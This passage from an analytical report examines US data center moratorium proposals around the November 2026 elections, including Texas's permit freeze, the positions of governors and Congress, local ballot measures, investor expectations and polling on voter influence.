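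But his answer doesn't fit the 11 stormwater approvals, which developers need before they break ground. The approvals included coverage for Crusoe's campus in Abilene and EdgeConneX's in Cedar Creek.

The approvals had gone through automatically. Abbott's order depended on checking whether each site was a data center, but when a company filed a notice of intent, TCEQ's online system approved it without waiting for anyone at the agency to check.

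TCEQ at first said it was complying with the directive (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). In a letter dated 19 October, its interim executive director told Abbott that staff were screening pending applications and had paused those the directive covered. But within days the agency suspended 17 construction approvals. On 21 October it also shut down its online permit filing system and required paper forms so that staff could review applications (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas environmental agency shuts down online permit filing system*, a Texas Tribune article reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror). The shutdown also affected companies in other industries, which used the same system for air and water permits.

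Even then, the freeze was incomplete. *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged* (Larned, 2026) reported on 26 October that the agency had suspended stormwater notices for data centers but appeared to be handling emissions certifications and some pollution notices as before.

Sam Law, who wrote FracTracker's report, argued that the mistakes proved the need for a moratorium "backed by legislation". A law could set clearer definitions and penalties, but TCEQ staff would still have to work out which warehouse, generator or gas plant belonged to a data center. The freeze was probably most effective in the last two weeks before the election, after staff began to check applications by hand.

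### Hinojosa's program

In July, before Abbott's permit freeze, Hinojosa called on him to impose a moratorium by emergency executive order until the legislature met. Her campaign's *Data Centers* page also says he should immediately call a special session to repeal the tax breaks and pass protections for residents. Texas governors can call special sessions at any time, so he didn't need to wait for the regular session in January 2027.

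Her campaign's *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) lists the laws she wanted:

- Developers must hire skilled, licensed union labor.
- Data center companies may not use non-disclosure agreements.
- They must prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water, including the hidden costs of grid upgrades and new power plants.
- The state must stop subsidizing data centers.
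- A data center's water contract becomes unenforceable if it threatens a community's supply.
- Texans get a say in whether and how data centers come to their communities.

A large company could meet most of these conditions. Union labor might raise construction costs, and the end of subsidies certainly would, but neither would stop a well-funded project. The water rule is riskier for developers, because a lender may hesitate to finance a building that could lose its cooling water in a drought. But developers can use less water or find a source that no town depends on.

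The last item could matter most, but Hinojosa left it vague. A "seat at the table" could mean a public hearing, which would add some time and inconvenience, or it could mean the power to refuse a project, which many Texas towns and counties lack.

She was also unclear about how long the moratorium would last. In July she described a pause until a legislative session, which could have ended soon after lawmakers convened in January. In an interview with the television station KTAB before the election, she said it would apply to "any new permits" and stay in place "until we pass those laws". That could take much longer if lawmakers refused to pass her bills, because the Texas legislature holds a regular session only every two years.

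A moratorium on "any new permits" would also affect projects under construction. It would leave a half-built campus without power if the campus still needed an air permit for its turbines, whereas a moratorium only on new data centers might spare it.

### How the two pauses compared

| | Abbott's orders | Hinojosa's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | ERCOT grid connections from 3 August and TCEQ permits from 21 September | "Any new permits" for data centers |
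| Duration | No fixed date | No fixed date |
| What would end the pause | State agencies finish their audits | The legislature passes new protections |
| Sales-tax exemption | Repeal in the 2027 session | Repeal in an immediate special session |
| Other new laws | Water-efficient cooling, setbacks, noise limits and payment for grid costs | Union labor, no non-disclosure agreements, limits on water contracts, proof about household bills and a say for communities |

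The candidates disagreed more about when to let projects restart than about which ones to stop. Abbott's pause depended on agencies that answered to him or his appointees, so he had considerable influence over when it ended. Hinojosa's moratorium depended on a legislature that Republicans controlled during the campaign, so she might have been unable to end it without breaking her promise. This made her version harder for developers to plan around, even though several of the laws she wanted overlapped with his.

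Hinojosa argued that Abbott's pause was an election tactic. On the day he announced the audit, she said the pause "could be for one day – and no one buys it" (her campaign's *Hinojosa on Abbott's Data Center Political Theater*, 2026). On her website, she called a temporary moratorium "a scam" that Abbott would probably lift on 4 November, the day after the vote.

She also pointed to his donors. Her campaign's *Hinojosa on Data Center Companies Supporting Abbott's Data Center Plan* (2026) lists seven contributions that add up to nearly $3 million. Two donors who gave $500,000 each have direct ties to the industry. Kelcy Warren runs a company that supplies natural gas to data centers, and Rhett Bennett owns one that builds them. Others have weaker ties, such as a $1 million donor whose firm leases warehouses to Google. Donors like these had reason to prefer an audit to a ban, but Abbott froze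 permits a month later, which is hard to explain as a favor to people who wanted to build data centers.

Abbott defended the audits as a way to get facts the state needed before it approved anything else. His spokesman told The Daily Signal that the governor would work with the legislature to turn his standards into law. Abbott could also point to a project his standards had helped stop. In July, the company Diode gave up plans for a data center near Cedar Creek Lake and told county officials that the project did not meet the governor's directives or the community's expectations (Office of the Texas Governor, *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott's Standards*, 2026). It is unclear which reason mattered more.

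The timing favors Hinojosa's explanation. Abbott became steadily stricter as the election approached, set no deadline for the audits, and didn't make sure that TCEQ had stopped approving permits until outside groups checked. The agency started issuing permits again within two weeks of his defeat. The audits could still have been useful, even if the motive was electoral. ERCOT had hundreds of gigawatts of requests to sort through, and Hinojosa would also have needed answers to Abbott's questions about water, power and subsidies before she could write her laws.

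## What other candidates and members of Congress proposed

Data centers were an issue in governors' races well beyond Texas. Two days before the election, Barkin and colleagues reviewed the 13 states where they expected the largest net additions of capacity (new capacity less retirements) in 2028, leaving out Virginia and Mississippi, which had no state elections that November. The 13 states accounted for 43.5 GW of an expected 62.2 GW nationwide, and ten of them were electing a governor. Of the 20 nominees, nine wanted to pause new construction and 11 wanted to place conditions on it, with a roughly even split by party.

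The count shows how far both parties had moved, but it depends on judgment calls. Barkin and colleagues estimated that if the less restrictive candidate won every race, states with a governor who favored a pause would have only 5.7 GW of the 2028 capacity. Texas had about 18 GW, close to 30% of the national total, so they must have counted Abbott as a supporter of conditions rather than a pause, even though he had frozen permits six weeks earlier. They also counted both Ohio nominees as supporters of a pause, although the plans the two announced in the summer look more like conditions.

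### Georgia

Keisha Lance Bottoms, a former mayor of Atlanta and the Democratic nominee for governor, made one of the broadest proposals. In April she said that as governor she would "ask for a pause in construction on data centers throughout the state", according to Capitol Beat (2026). Bunch (2026) reported in *Where they stand* that by September she was calling for a pause on the development and construction of new data centers while officials assessed their effects on the economy and communities. She set no end date, so the pause would last until the state finished its assessment.

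It is unclear whether Bottoms could do this alone. She could try to pause state air permits, as Hochul had done in New York, but stopping projects that already have their permits would probably take a new law. Georgia's legislators had considered a moratorium and cuts to the state's tax breaks in their 2026 session and passed neither, although a state report estimated that the breaks would cost $2.5 billion in revenue that year.

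A pause would affect a lot of construction, because metro Atlanta had more data center space being built in the first half of 2026 than any other part of the country. In July, OpenAI announced a $20 billion campus in Effingham County, near Savannah, which would draw 3.2 GW. Senator Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, visited the site and called for a statewide moratorium, citing a lack of transparency (Raphael Warnock's office, *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*).

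Governor Brian Kemp, a Republican near the end of his final term, said OpenAI had met with local officials and utilities in advance. But residents got only one day's notice of the company's open house. There, company representatives told visitors that diesel generators would back up a small part of the system. Beth Remmes of the environmental group Georgia Interfaith Power & Light wanted to know how much, and wanted it in writing.

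Kemp called a statewide moratorium "irresponsible". He said communities should decide whether they wanted a data center, and that he worried more about China winning the race to develop AI. Rick Jackson, the Republican nominee to succeed him, proposed stricter rules, under which a project would need local support, an analysis of its financial benefits, full payment of its utility costs, a transparency agreement and strict environmental standards.

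Jackson's requirement for local support could be as restrictive as a pause in counties where most people object to data centers, and judging by the polls, there are many such counties. But a county that wanted a data center could have one immediately, whereas under Bottoms's plan it would have to wait for the state.

Bottoms had a mixed record on the issue because her administration in Atlanta had helped a smaller data center go ahead. Her campaign said that project was very different from the huge campuses companies now wanted to build.

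### Ohio

Amy Acton, the Democratic nominee in Ohio, announced a "conditional moratorium" on 27 July. Signal Ohio lists the conditions for new data centers:

- Operators and their investors must pay for their own gas, water and electricity, and show that they won't push up electricity costs.
- They may not sign non-disclosure agreements with local officials.
- Union workers must build, maintain and operate the data center.
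- It must meet standards for water use, air quality and quality of life.
- Developers should build on abandoned industrial or commercial sites instead of farmland.

Acton's plan has no end date and doesn't need one, because each project could go ahead once it met the terms. If a developer wanted to put a 300-megawatt data center on the site of an old steelworks, hired union workers and paid for a new substation, it might lose little time. A developer that has already bought 500 acres of farmland would have a much bigger problem, because it can't change the site without starting again.

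Acton's plan would therefore block only developers who can't or won't meet its terms. Signal Ohio noted that calling it a moratorium did signal a different starting point from the Republican legislature's plan. Under Acton's plan, the state would refuse new data centers unless they qualified, while the legislature's plan would allow them and set rules.

It was unclear which parts Acton could carry out without that legislature. The governor appoints the five members of the state's utility commission, which sets rates and terms for data centers, according to Henry in *Gubernatorial candidates highlight data center plans*. But their terms are staggered, so a new governor can't replace them all at once. A requirement to hire union labor on private projects would probably need a law.

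Vivek Ramaswamy, Acton's Republican opponent, called Ohio's data center boom a "good thing" in March 2025. By June 2026 he was saying that developers should bring their own energy or pay for what they used, and he dismissed an outright ban as glib. In August he announced three requirements he called nonnegotiable, including free electricity for families who live near a data center (The Vindicator's *Ramaswamy, Acton take positions on data centers* (2026)).

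That could cost a developer much more in a suburb than in open country. If 2,000 nearby households each used $1,800 of electricity a year, the annual bill would be $3.6 million, which a company spending billions on a campus could easily afford.

Republicans in the legislature went further than Acton on taxes. The state's tax exemption for data centers cost $1.6 billion in 2025, more than ten times what tax officials had estimated. House Bill 646 would have cut the exemption in half and made large data centers supply their own power or pay to offset their demand on the grid, but the bill stalled in June when Republicans disagreed about the exemption. Acton proposed recovering money from developers who broke their promises on jobs, but didn't call for reducing the exemption. Ohio's outgoing Republican governor, Mike DeWine, had already stopped considering new requests for the exemption, according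 to MultiState.

### Alabama, Pennsylvania and Oregon

In Alabama, Doug Jones, the Democratic candidate for governor, promised to pause data center construction for one year. *Doug's Plan to Declare a One-Year Moratorium on Data Centers*, his campaign's page on the proposal, says the pause would let the state study data centers' effects on residents and explain them to the public. The word "declare" suggests that he would use an executive order. If so, he would face the question that lawyers raised about New York's order, which is how much a governor can stop without a new law.

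Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, set conditions for data-center developers in an executive order on 18 August. In it he accused developers of "predatory" behavior toward communities but did not impose a moratorium, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development* (2026). He could attach terms to state permits without waiting for the legislature. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, also set out restrictions by executive order.

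Oregon's Tina Kotek had already frozen state permits until July 2027, so her re-election would continue a pause that was under way.

These governors had New York's example to work from. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) suggested in July that others might copy Hochul's approach of acting by executive order while negotiating a broader law. Hochul had changed course quickly, as MultiState had reported earlier in the year that she had signaled opposition to the moratorium bill in her legislature.

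### The national moratorium bill

The campaign for a national pause began outside Congress. In a December 2025 letter, a coalition of advocacy groups asked members of Congress to support a moratorium on approving and building data centers (Food & Water Watch, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!*, 2025). On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic cosponsors (Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

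Ocasio-Cortez's bill would immediately stop construction of new AI data centers and expansion of existing ones. It covers facilities used for large-scale AI development or with more than 20 megawatts of power capacity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). New York's order starts at 50 megawatts and affects only certain state permits, so the federal bill would stop many more projects.

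It would also last much longer than most state pauses, because Congress would first have to regulate AI itself. To end the moratorium, it would need to pass laws that:

- require the government to review AI products before companies release them;
- prevent job losses and share the economic gains with workers;
- set labor standards for the industry, such as prevailing wages and union protections;
- ensure that data centers don't raise electricity costs, worsen environmental damage or go ahead without community approval;
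- end government subsidies for future data centers.

Even those laws wouldn't end the moratorium unless they said so explicitly. It would remain until Congress passed legislation and "such legislation expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the text quoted by the Washington Examiner in *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A president who supported the moratorium could veto a law ending it, and a large enough Senate minority could block one, so the moratorium would be hard to undo for the same reasons the bill is hard to pass.

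The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without equivalent safety, labor and environmental laws. Few countries have all three, so the ban could close most foreign markets to American chipmakers while the moratorium reduced demand at home. Data centers would have to report their water and energy use, wastewater, wages and financing. Companies could comply with the reporting rules without stopping construction, and residents have often asked for this information.

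Bernie Sanders argues that AI is changing society faster than Congress can understand it, and that a pause would give democracy time to catch up. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), his office supported this by quoting AI executives who had said they would like to slow down. But two of them, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had said so on the condition that other countries slowed down too. The bill would bind only the United States, although its export ban is meant to pressure other countries.

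### The Ratepayer Protection Act

The data center bill that got furthest in Congress was H.R. 9340, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced on 18 June 2026. To protect ratepayers, the customers who pay a utility's bills, it would create a federal standard under which large power users pay "the full, incremental costs of upgrades" that serve them (U.S. House of Representatives, *Ratepayer Protection Act*, 2026). It would not impose a pause on data centers. As introduced, it applied to projects of 100 megawatts or more, according to Argus Media's *House committee advances data center power bill* (2026).

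For example, a utility might need to spend $300 million on power lines for a new data center. If it spread the cost over a million customers, each would pay $300 over time, even if they never benefited from the lines. Under the standard, the developer would pay the whole $300 million.

However, the bill would only require state regulators to consider the standard. It would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which requires each state's commission to hold a hearing on a federal standard and decide whether to adopt or reject it. States such as Texas and Oregon had already adopted similar rules for data centers, so the bill would matter most in states that had not.

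The Ratepayer Protection Act attracted support from both parties. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 52 to 0 on 21 July (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, 2026), and the full House passed it in September (Merino, *House passes bill to shield households from data center energy costs*, 2026). To become law, it would also have to pass the Senate, where the Energy and Natural Resources Committee needed to consider the companion bill, S. 5028, according to BTW Media.

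The committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, promoted the bill, which made it the closest thing to a Republican alternative to the moratorium. Several Democrats voted for it but thought it was too weak. Paul Tonko of New York told colleagues, "We are not doing what this moment demands of us" (E&E News, *House committee narrows data center energy bill*). His criticism was fair on household bills, since a state can ignore the standard. But the bill was good news for investors if Congress went no further, because the biggest companies had already signed a White House pledge to pay these costs.

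### What Democratic leaders endorsed

Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, surprised his colleagues on 24 June by backing a national moratorium on AI data centers. He warned that data centers could use more than 15% of US electricity by 2030 (Frank Pallone's office, *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

Within two days, the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, the United Association (2026), wrote to Pallone that his position was "little more than pandering to extreme activists and special interests". The union has more than 400,000 members, including more than 12,000 in New Jersey, and has a direct interest in the question because its members build data centers. A national pause is awkward for Democrats because they rely on support from both construction unions and environmental groups.

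Democratic leaders did not endorse a moratorium. House leader Hakeem Jeffries said it was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment" (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). Senate leader Chuck Schumer told union leaders on 14 July that data centers must pay their fair share, but that "we have not said, 'Don't build data centers.'"

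By late July, Pallone had softened his position. He said in *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) that he would first pursue federal rules on pollution, siting and household costs, and that a moratorium was a real possibility if those failed. He was still gathering information from companies and had no specific bill yet. Castor, the Democratic sponsor of the Ratepayer Protection Act, opposed the moratorium: "I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now.'"

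The election encouraged the moratorium's supporters. On 17 November a group of House Democrats and members-elect called for the Sanders bill at a Capitol press conference. They included Jim McGovern of Massachusetts and Chellie Pingree of Maine, both senior members of important committees, according to *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026). The next day Guthrie still firmly opposed a pause, as Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy*.

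### Could a national moratorium become law?

Bills that haven't become law die when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez will need to reintroduce theirs after the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027.

A House committee would probably be the easiest stage for the moratorium to clear. Pallone is likely to chair Energy and Commerce, and McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which decides what reaches the House floor. McGovern has said that members should at least get a chance to vote on the moratorium (NOTUS, *A Democratic Reckoning on Data Centers Is Coming*). But the Rules Committee normally follows the majority party's leaders, who may not want to force members from districts with many construction workers to take a position.

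The bill would need 218 votes to pass the House if every member voted. In June it had ten formal supporters, Ocasio-Cortez and her nine cosponsors. More Democrats have endorsed it since, and the party won a large majority in November, but members who share Castor's view could still defeat it.

A moratorium would be harder to pass in the Senate, where the cloture rule requires 60 of the 100 senators to end debate on most bills, so a minority can block them. Democrats and their independent allies held 47 seats before the election. They needed to gain four to take control but would have needed 13 to reach 60, so a moratorium would almost certainly need Republican votes. The majority could change the rule, as each party has done for nominations, but its leader hasn't endorsed the moratorium bill.

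Even without the cloture rule, President Trump could veto the bill. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A party with 250 House seats would then need at least 40 votes from the other party.

A national moratorium has very little chance of becoming law before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Siegel reached a similar conclusion about aggressive regulation in July, when he thought Democrats might win only the House. Winning the Senate as well lets them bring more bills to a vote, but Trump can still veto them. An investor who sold shares on 5 November expecting Congress to stop construction soon would have been mistaken. A narrower law about household bills is much more plausible, since the House has already passed one with votes from both parties.

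### What a congressional majority can do on its own

A House majority can investigate without the Senate or the president. In July, Pallone wrote to Elon Musk about SpaceXAI's data centers in the Memphis area, which had run gas turbines before seeking air pollution permits. He asked for records on emissions, power and water, and for site visits. Pallone said SpaceXAI was not providing useful information, unlike most of the companies his staff had met.

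As a member of the minority, he could only ask companies for documents or testimony. A committee chair can usually issue subpoenas, which legally require companies to provide them. A hearing can uncover information that a state regulator or a court could then use, though it can't revoke a permit. It could also help residents whose local officials have signed non-disclosure agreements.

Spending bills give the majority more direct influence. The Senate must also pass them and the president must sign them, but both sides have a reason to compromise because the government partly shuts down without them. Pingree is in line to chair the House subcommittee that funds the Interior Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). She could try to add a clause barring the EPA from spending money on its plan to let developers start building before they have a major air permit. If Trump accepted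 it, developers would have to wait for the permit before starting to build.

The Senate majority can also refuse to confirm the president's nominees, including those to FERC, the federal energy regulator. This could delay federal efforts to speed up data centers' connection to the grid, but only when FERC has vacant seats.

### The dispute over state authority

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation that urged Congress to speed up permits for data centers and limit states' power to regulate, according to ArcaMax. Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies can't plan around 50 sets of rules and that the country will fall behind China if they try. Opponents reply that Congress has passed almost nothing to replace the state rules that pre-emption would remove.

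Most of that dispute concerns state laws on AI products, such as safety and liability rules. In his December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, Trump told officials drafting a federal proposal not to override state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general reforms to permitting. A pre-emption law written that way might leave a permit freeze like Oregon's in place. But those reforms could include a federal deadline for air permit decisions, which would make a freeze much harder to maintain.

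The new majority has the most power here because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. House leaders can decline to schedule a vote on a pre-emption bill, and the president can't force them to hold one. Federal agencies can still try to limit state authority under existing law, and states would then have to fight them in court. FERC, for example, might try this if it takes a larger role in connecting data centers to the grid. But as long as Democrats hold either chamber and want to protect the states' powers, Congress is unlikely to stop a governor from freezing permits.

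## What investors expected and what voters decided on 3 November

Investors knew before the vote that Democrats might win Congress and that many Democratic candidates wanted to restrict data centers. Share prices already reflect what investors expect, so an election result should move them only to the extent that it is a surprise.

Suppose a share in an AI company would be worth $100 if Republicans kept at least one chamber of Congress and $90 if Democrats won both. If investors put the chance of a Democratic sweep at 60%, the share should trade at about $94 before the vote (0.6 × $90 + 0.4 × $100) and lose $4, or 4.3%, after a sweep. If they put the chance at 90%, the share should trade at $91 and lose only $1. A large fall after a widely expected result therefore needs another explanation, such as a surprise in another race or bad news unrelated to the election.

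### Warnings in October

Market watchers saw a Democratic sweep as the midterm outcome most threatening to AI stocks, according to Gulf Times' *Investors see risk from US polls as data centre backlash builds* (2026), a Reuters report printed on 24 October. Parts of the AI sector had already stumbled in the previous weeks over worries about CoreWeave's debt, and much of the stock market's rise depended on AI infrastructure spending, which looked likely to top $1 trillion in 2027.

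The analysts Reuters interviewed were more worried about hearings than about new laws. Brian Gardner of the investment bank Stifel predicted investigations that could produce bad headlines. Matt Gertken of BCA Research, an investment research firm, expected Trump to block any bill that would seriously slow construction.

A sweep was also the most likely result on Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The most likely of several outcomes can still have less than a 50% chance, so a sweep could reasonably have moved prices, but it can't have astonished many professional investors.

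On 31 October, Peck (2026) reported in *Why Wall Street is watching governor races* that Morgan Stanley also thought a sweep would be the worst result for investor sentiment about AI, particularly if opponents of data centers won state and local races too. Peck added that even a sweep wouldn't necessarily cause a broad sell-off or end AI spending. Ariana Salvatore, the bank's head of US public policy research, still expected companies to keep investing heavily, saying "the capex narrative is still intact." Peck thought hyperscalers would cope and that neoclouds, which were already facing higher costs, were more at risk. Morgan Stanley saw a possible benefit for credit markets, because companies that build more slowly need to borrow less.

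Salvatore advised watching the governors' races, since state leaders have the most direct power over construction. Cleanview, a research firm that tracks data center projects, estimated that ten of these races would help set the rules for 67.4 GW of planned data centers, more than the capacity then operating in the United States. It put the investment in those projects at $2.5 trillion, or about $37 billion per gigawatt. These totals are much larger than the amount the election put at risk, because many of the projects could go ahead under either candidate and some would probably never have opened anyway.

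Analysts watched Texas most closely. Maxwell Shulman of the consulting firm Beacon Policy Advisors ranked it first among states with a lot of planned construction, a competitive race and candidates who disagreed about data centers. Investors therefore had reason to take Gina Hinojosa's chances seriously. But Texas had not elected a Democratic governor since 1990, so her victory was probably a bigger surprise than the sweep of Congress.

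The result in Texas was also less surprising than a move from no restrictions to a moratorium would have been, because Governor Abbott had already frozen permits. Investors had to reconsider how long a pause would last. Hinojosa had predicted that Abbott would lift the freeze the day after the election.

### Congress, governors and state legislatures

By 10 November Democrats had 54 Senate seats and 254 House seats, according to the AI business newsletter *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). Two Senate races, both leaning Democratic, and more than 25 House races were still open. Democrats had needed to gain four Senate seats and had gained at least seven.

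The size of the victory may have surprised investors who expected a narrow one, but it barely changed what Congress could do about data centers. Even with 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate on most bills and 11 to override a veto.

The governors' races mattered more. Democrats ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, as PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported. The winners, Hinojosa, Amy Acton and Keisha Lance Bottoms, had all campaigned on some kind of data-center moratorium.

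Michigan and New Mexico also elected governors who had promised to stop or pause construction, according to *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (Stock and Thornton, 2026). The winners in New York and Oregon had pledged to extend existing pauses. In Alaska and Kansas, candidates who wanted a moratorium were ahead on 6 November, but news organizations had not yet called the races.

Stock and Thornton cite Cleanview data showing that about 40% of pending US data center capacity is in states whose newly elected governors had promised to stop or pause construction. They include Ohio, although Acton's "conditional moratorium" would let a project proceed once it met her terms.

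Democrats also took the Texas House, one of ten state legislative chambers they won from Republicans, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The House win helps Hinojosa, but Republicans kept the Texas Senate and can still block the laws that she said would end her moratorium.

In Ohio, Republicans lost the House supermajority they would need to override Acton's vetoes without Democratic help. Control of the Georgia House was still uncertain on 5 November.

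### The local ballot measures

Voters in ten states also decided local measures on data centers, but no state held a statewide vote on the issue. Opponents in Ohio had proposed a constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts but did not collect the required 413,487 signatures by 1 July (Montminy 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*).

Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks US elections, counted 41 local measures. The side that wanted to limit development won 40 of them. Grouping the categories in Bonatesta's article gives these results:

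| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as a size limit | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved new zoning rules | 2 |
| Approved a requirement for a public vote on large projects | 2 |
| Approved a financial guarantee for developers seeking tax breaks | 1 |
| Rejected a rezoning, land use or agreement for a particular site | 6 |
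| Opposed data centers in a non-binding vote | 9 |
| Rejected a new review requirement | 1 |

Nine of the 40 votes against development were advisory. The other 31 had some direct effect, but not always on an active project. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February, and residents collected enough signatures to force a vote. About 80% voted to overturn the decision, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). The council had approved four separate rezonings, so this dispute accounts for four of the 40 results.

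**Bans and size limits.** Bans and size limits both rule out a large AI campus, such as a one-gigawatt site. A size limit, commonly 25 megawatts, still allows a small data center that serves a hospital or a local business, while a full ban excludes every data center. Sources differ on which measures count as full bans. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio towns that approved outright bans, while Bonatesta counts three full bans in the state. Ballotpedia classifies a ban with narrow exceptions as partial, which probably explains the difference.

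Voters in Grove City, Ohio, passed a milder restriction, Issue 28, with 55% of the vote. It requires voter approval for any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. It also sets enforceable standards for a development's impact on the community.

Suppose a developer proposes a 100-megawatt data center on 40 acres, with a cooling system that uses little water. The project is within the land and water limits but exceeds the power limit, so the developer must win a public vote as well as get the usual approvals. A 15-megawatt data center on the same site would not need a vote, but a 60-acre warehouse would.

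Polls suggest that the developer of the 100-megawatt project would probably lose the vote. But it could try to change residents' minds by offering lower bills or a community fund, which it would have no reason to do under a ban. The requirement could therefore block bad deals, though it would also add months of uncertainty to good ones.

### How strong the opposition was

Most of the local votes were not close. Lundry, who built a separate tracker of the measures, found that the median vote for restricting data centers was about 77%. Rules about procedure that didn't mention data centers averaged 51% support.

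The only vote that went in the industry's favor was on one of those rules. In Harwood, North Dakota, about 75% of 430 voters rejected a requirement for an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects. In *Voters across the country reject data centers*, Whalen (2026) describes this as a victory for data-center supporters. But the ballot language didn't mention data centers, so some people may have been voting against more bureaucracy.

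Most of the votes took place where opponents had already organized, so the places that voted were not a random sample of the country. Montminy notes that citizen petitions accounted for 31 of the 38 measures on the ballot as of September. An Ohio campaign called Conserve Ohio helped residents in many towns draft the ballot language. Lundry counted about 260,000 votes across all the measures, a tiny share of the national electorate.

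National surveys of voters, however, found similar opposition. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities opposed a data center in their community. According to Lundry, 76% of voters were opposed overall, with 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans against.

People can oppose a nearby data center without wanting to stop construction everywhere. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Ohioans seemed readier for a statewide pause. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% favored a temporary ban on new construction.

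### Why Bloomberg Economics counted 46 measures

Bloomberg Economics put the number of measures "approved or on track to pass" at 46, including at least 17 outright bans on large data centers. Stock and Thornton report the figure without explaining the method, but it matches Lundry's tracker, in which 46 of 47 measures went against data centers. The tracker is a plausible source because Bloomberg News had mentioned it in its coverage.

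Lundry's tracker has six more measures than Ballotpedia's list, with four more moratoriums in Maine, one more ban and one more advisory vote. Maine's secretary of state doesn't report results for local questions, according to Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the tracker's website, so Lundry's team had to get them from each town. This makes small-town votes in Maine easy to miss.

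Another way to reach 46 is to add Ballotpedia's 40 results to six measures that voters decided earlier in 2026, all of which also went against data centers. Bloomberg's 17 bans match Ballotpedia's five full and 12 partial bans, so Bloomberg may have used more than one source. Either way, "approved or on track to pass" is slightly misleading, because the total would include pro-data-center proposals that voters rejected.

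### Whether data centers decided votes

The most widely quoted evidence is NBC's exit poll. According to Whalen, 56% of respondents called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" when they chose a candidate for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took this to mean that data centers were a top issue for a majority.

That reading is too strong, because several other issues scored much higher. Lundry gives the shares of voters who called each one a crucial or major factor:

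| Issue | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% |
| Cost of living | 89% |
| War in Iran | 74% |
| Immigration enforcement | 73% |
| AI and data centers | 56% |

The poll shows that the issue was on many voters' minds, but not how many changed their vote because of it. A lifelong Democrat could call data centers crucial and still vote as in every previous election. The question also combined AI with data centers, so the result includes both people who feared losing their jobs to AI and people who feared a gas turbine near their homes.

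The wording of such questions greatly affects the answers. TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters on 29 October, split at random into two groups. It asked one group how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other group whether those positions had influenced their vote at all. Only 33% said yes, and it then asked them how much.

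OpenAI paid for the survey and had a reason to want a low number. But the direct question produced almost the same result as NBC's, and the random split makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss. Apparently, many people will say an issue mattered when the question is worded as if it did.

When pollsters made voters choose one issue, very few chose data centers or AI. TrueDot.ai found that 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, ranking them 14th out of 15. The Republican polling firm Cygnal found that only 1% gave AI as the main reason for their vote, the lowest share for any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Cygnal's respondents still named AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug companies, as industries that Democrats should crack down on.

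Questions that force voters to choose one issue probably understate the effect, because concerns about data centers and the cost of living overlap. In TrueDot.ai's survey, the most common worry about data centers was higher electricity bills. A voter angry about a power bill who blamed a data center for it could have chosen either issue.

A small effect could also decide a close race. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after running ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". If 3% of voters switched from Husted to Brown over data centers, they moved the margin by six points, and Husted would have won without that shift. But no poll has shown that this many voters switched over the issue.

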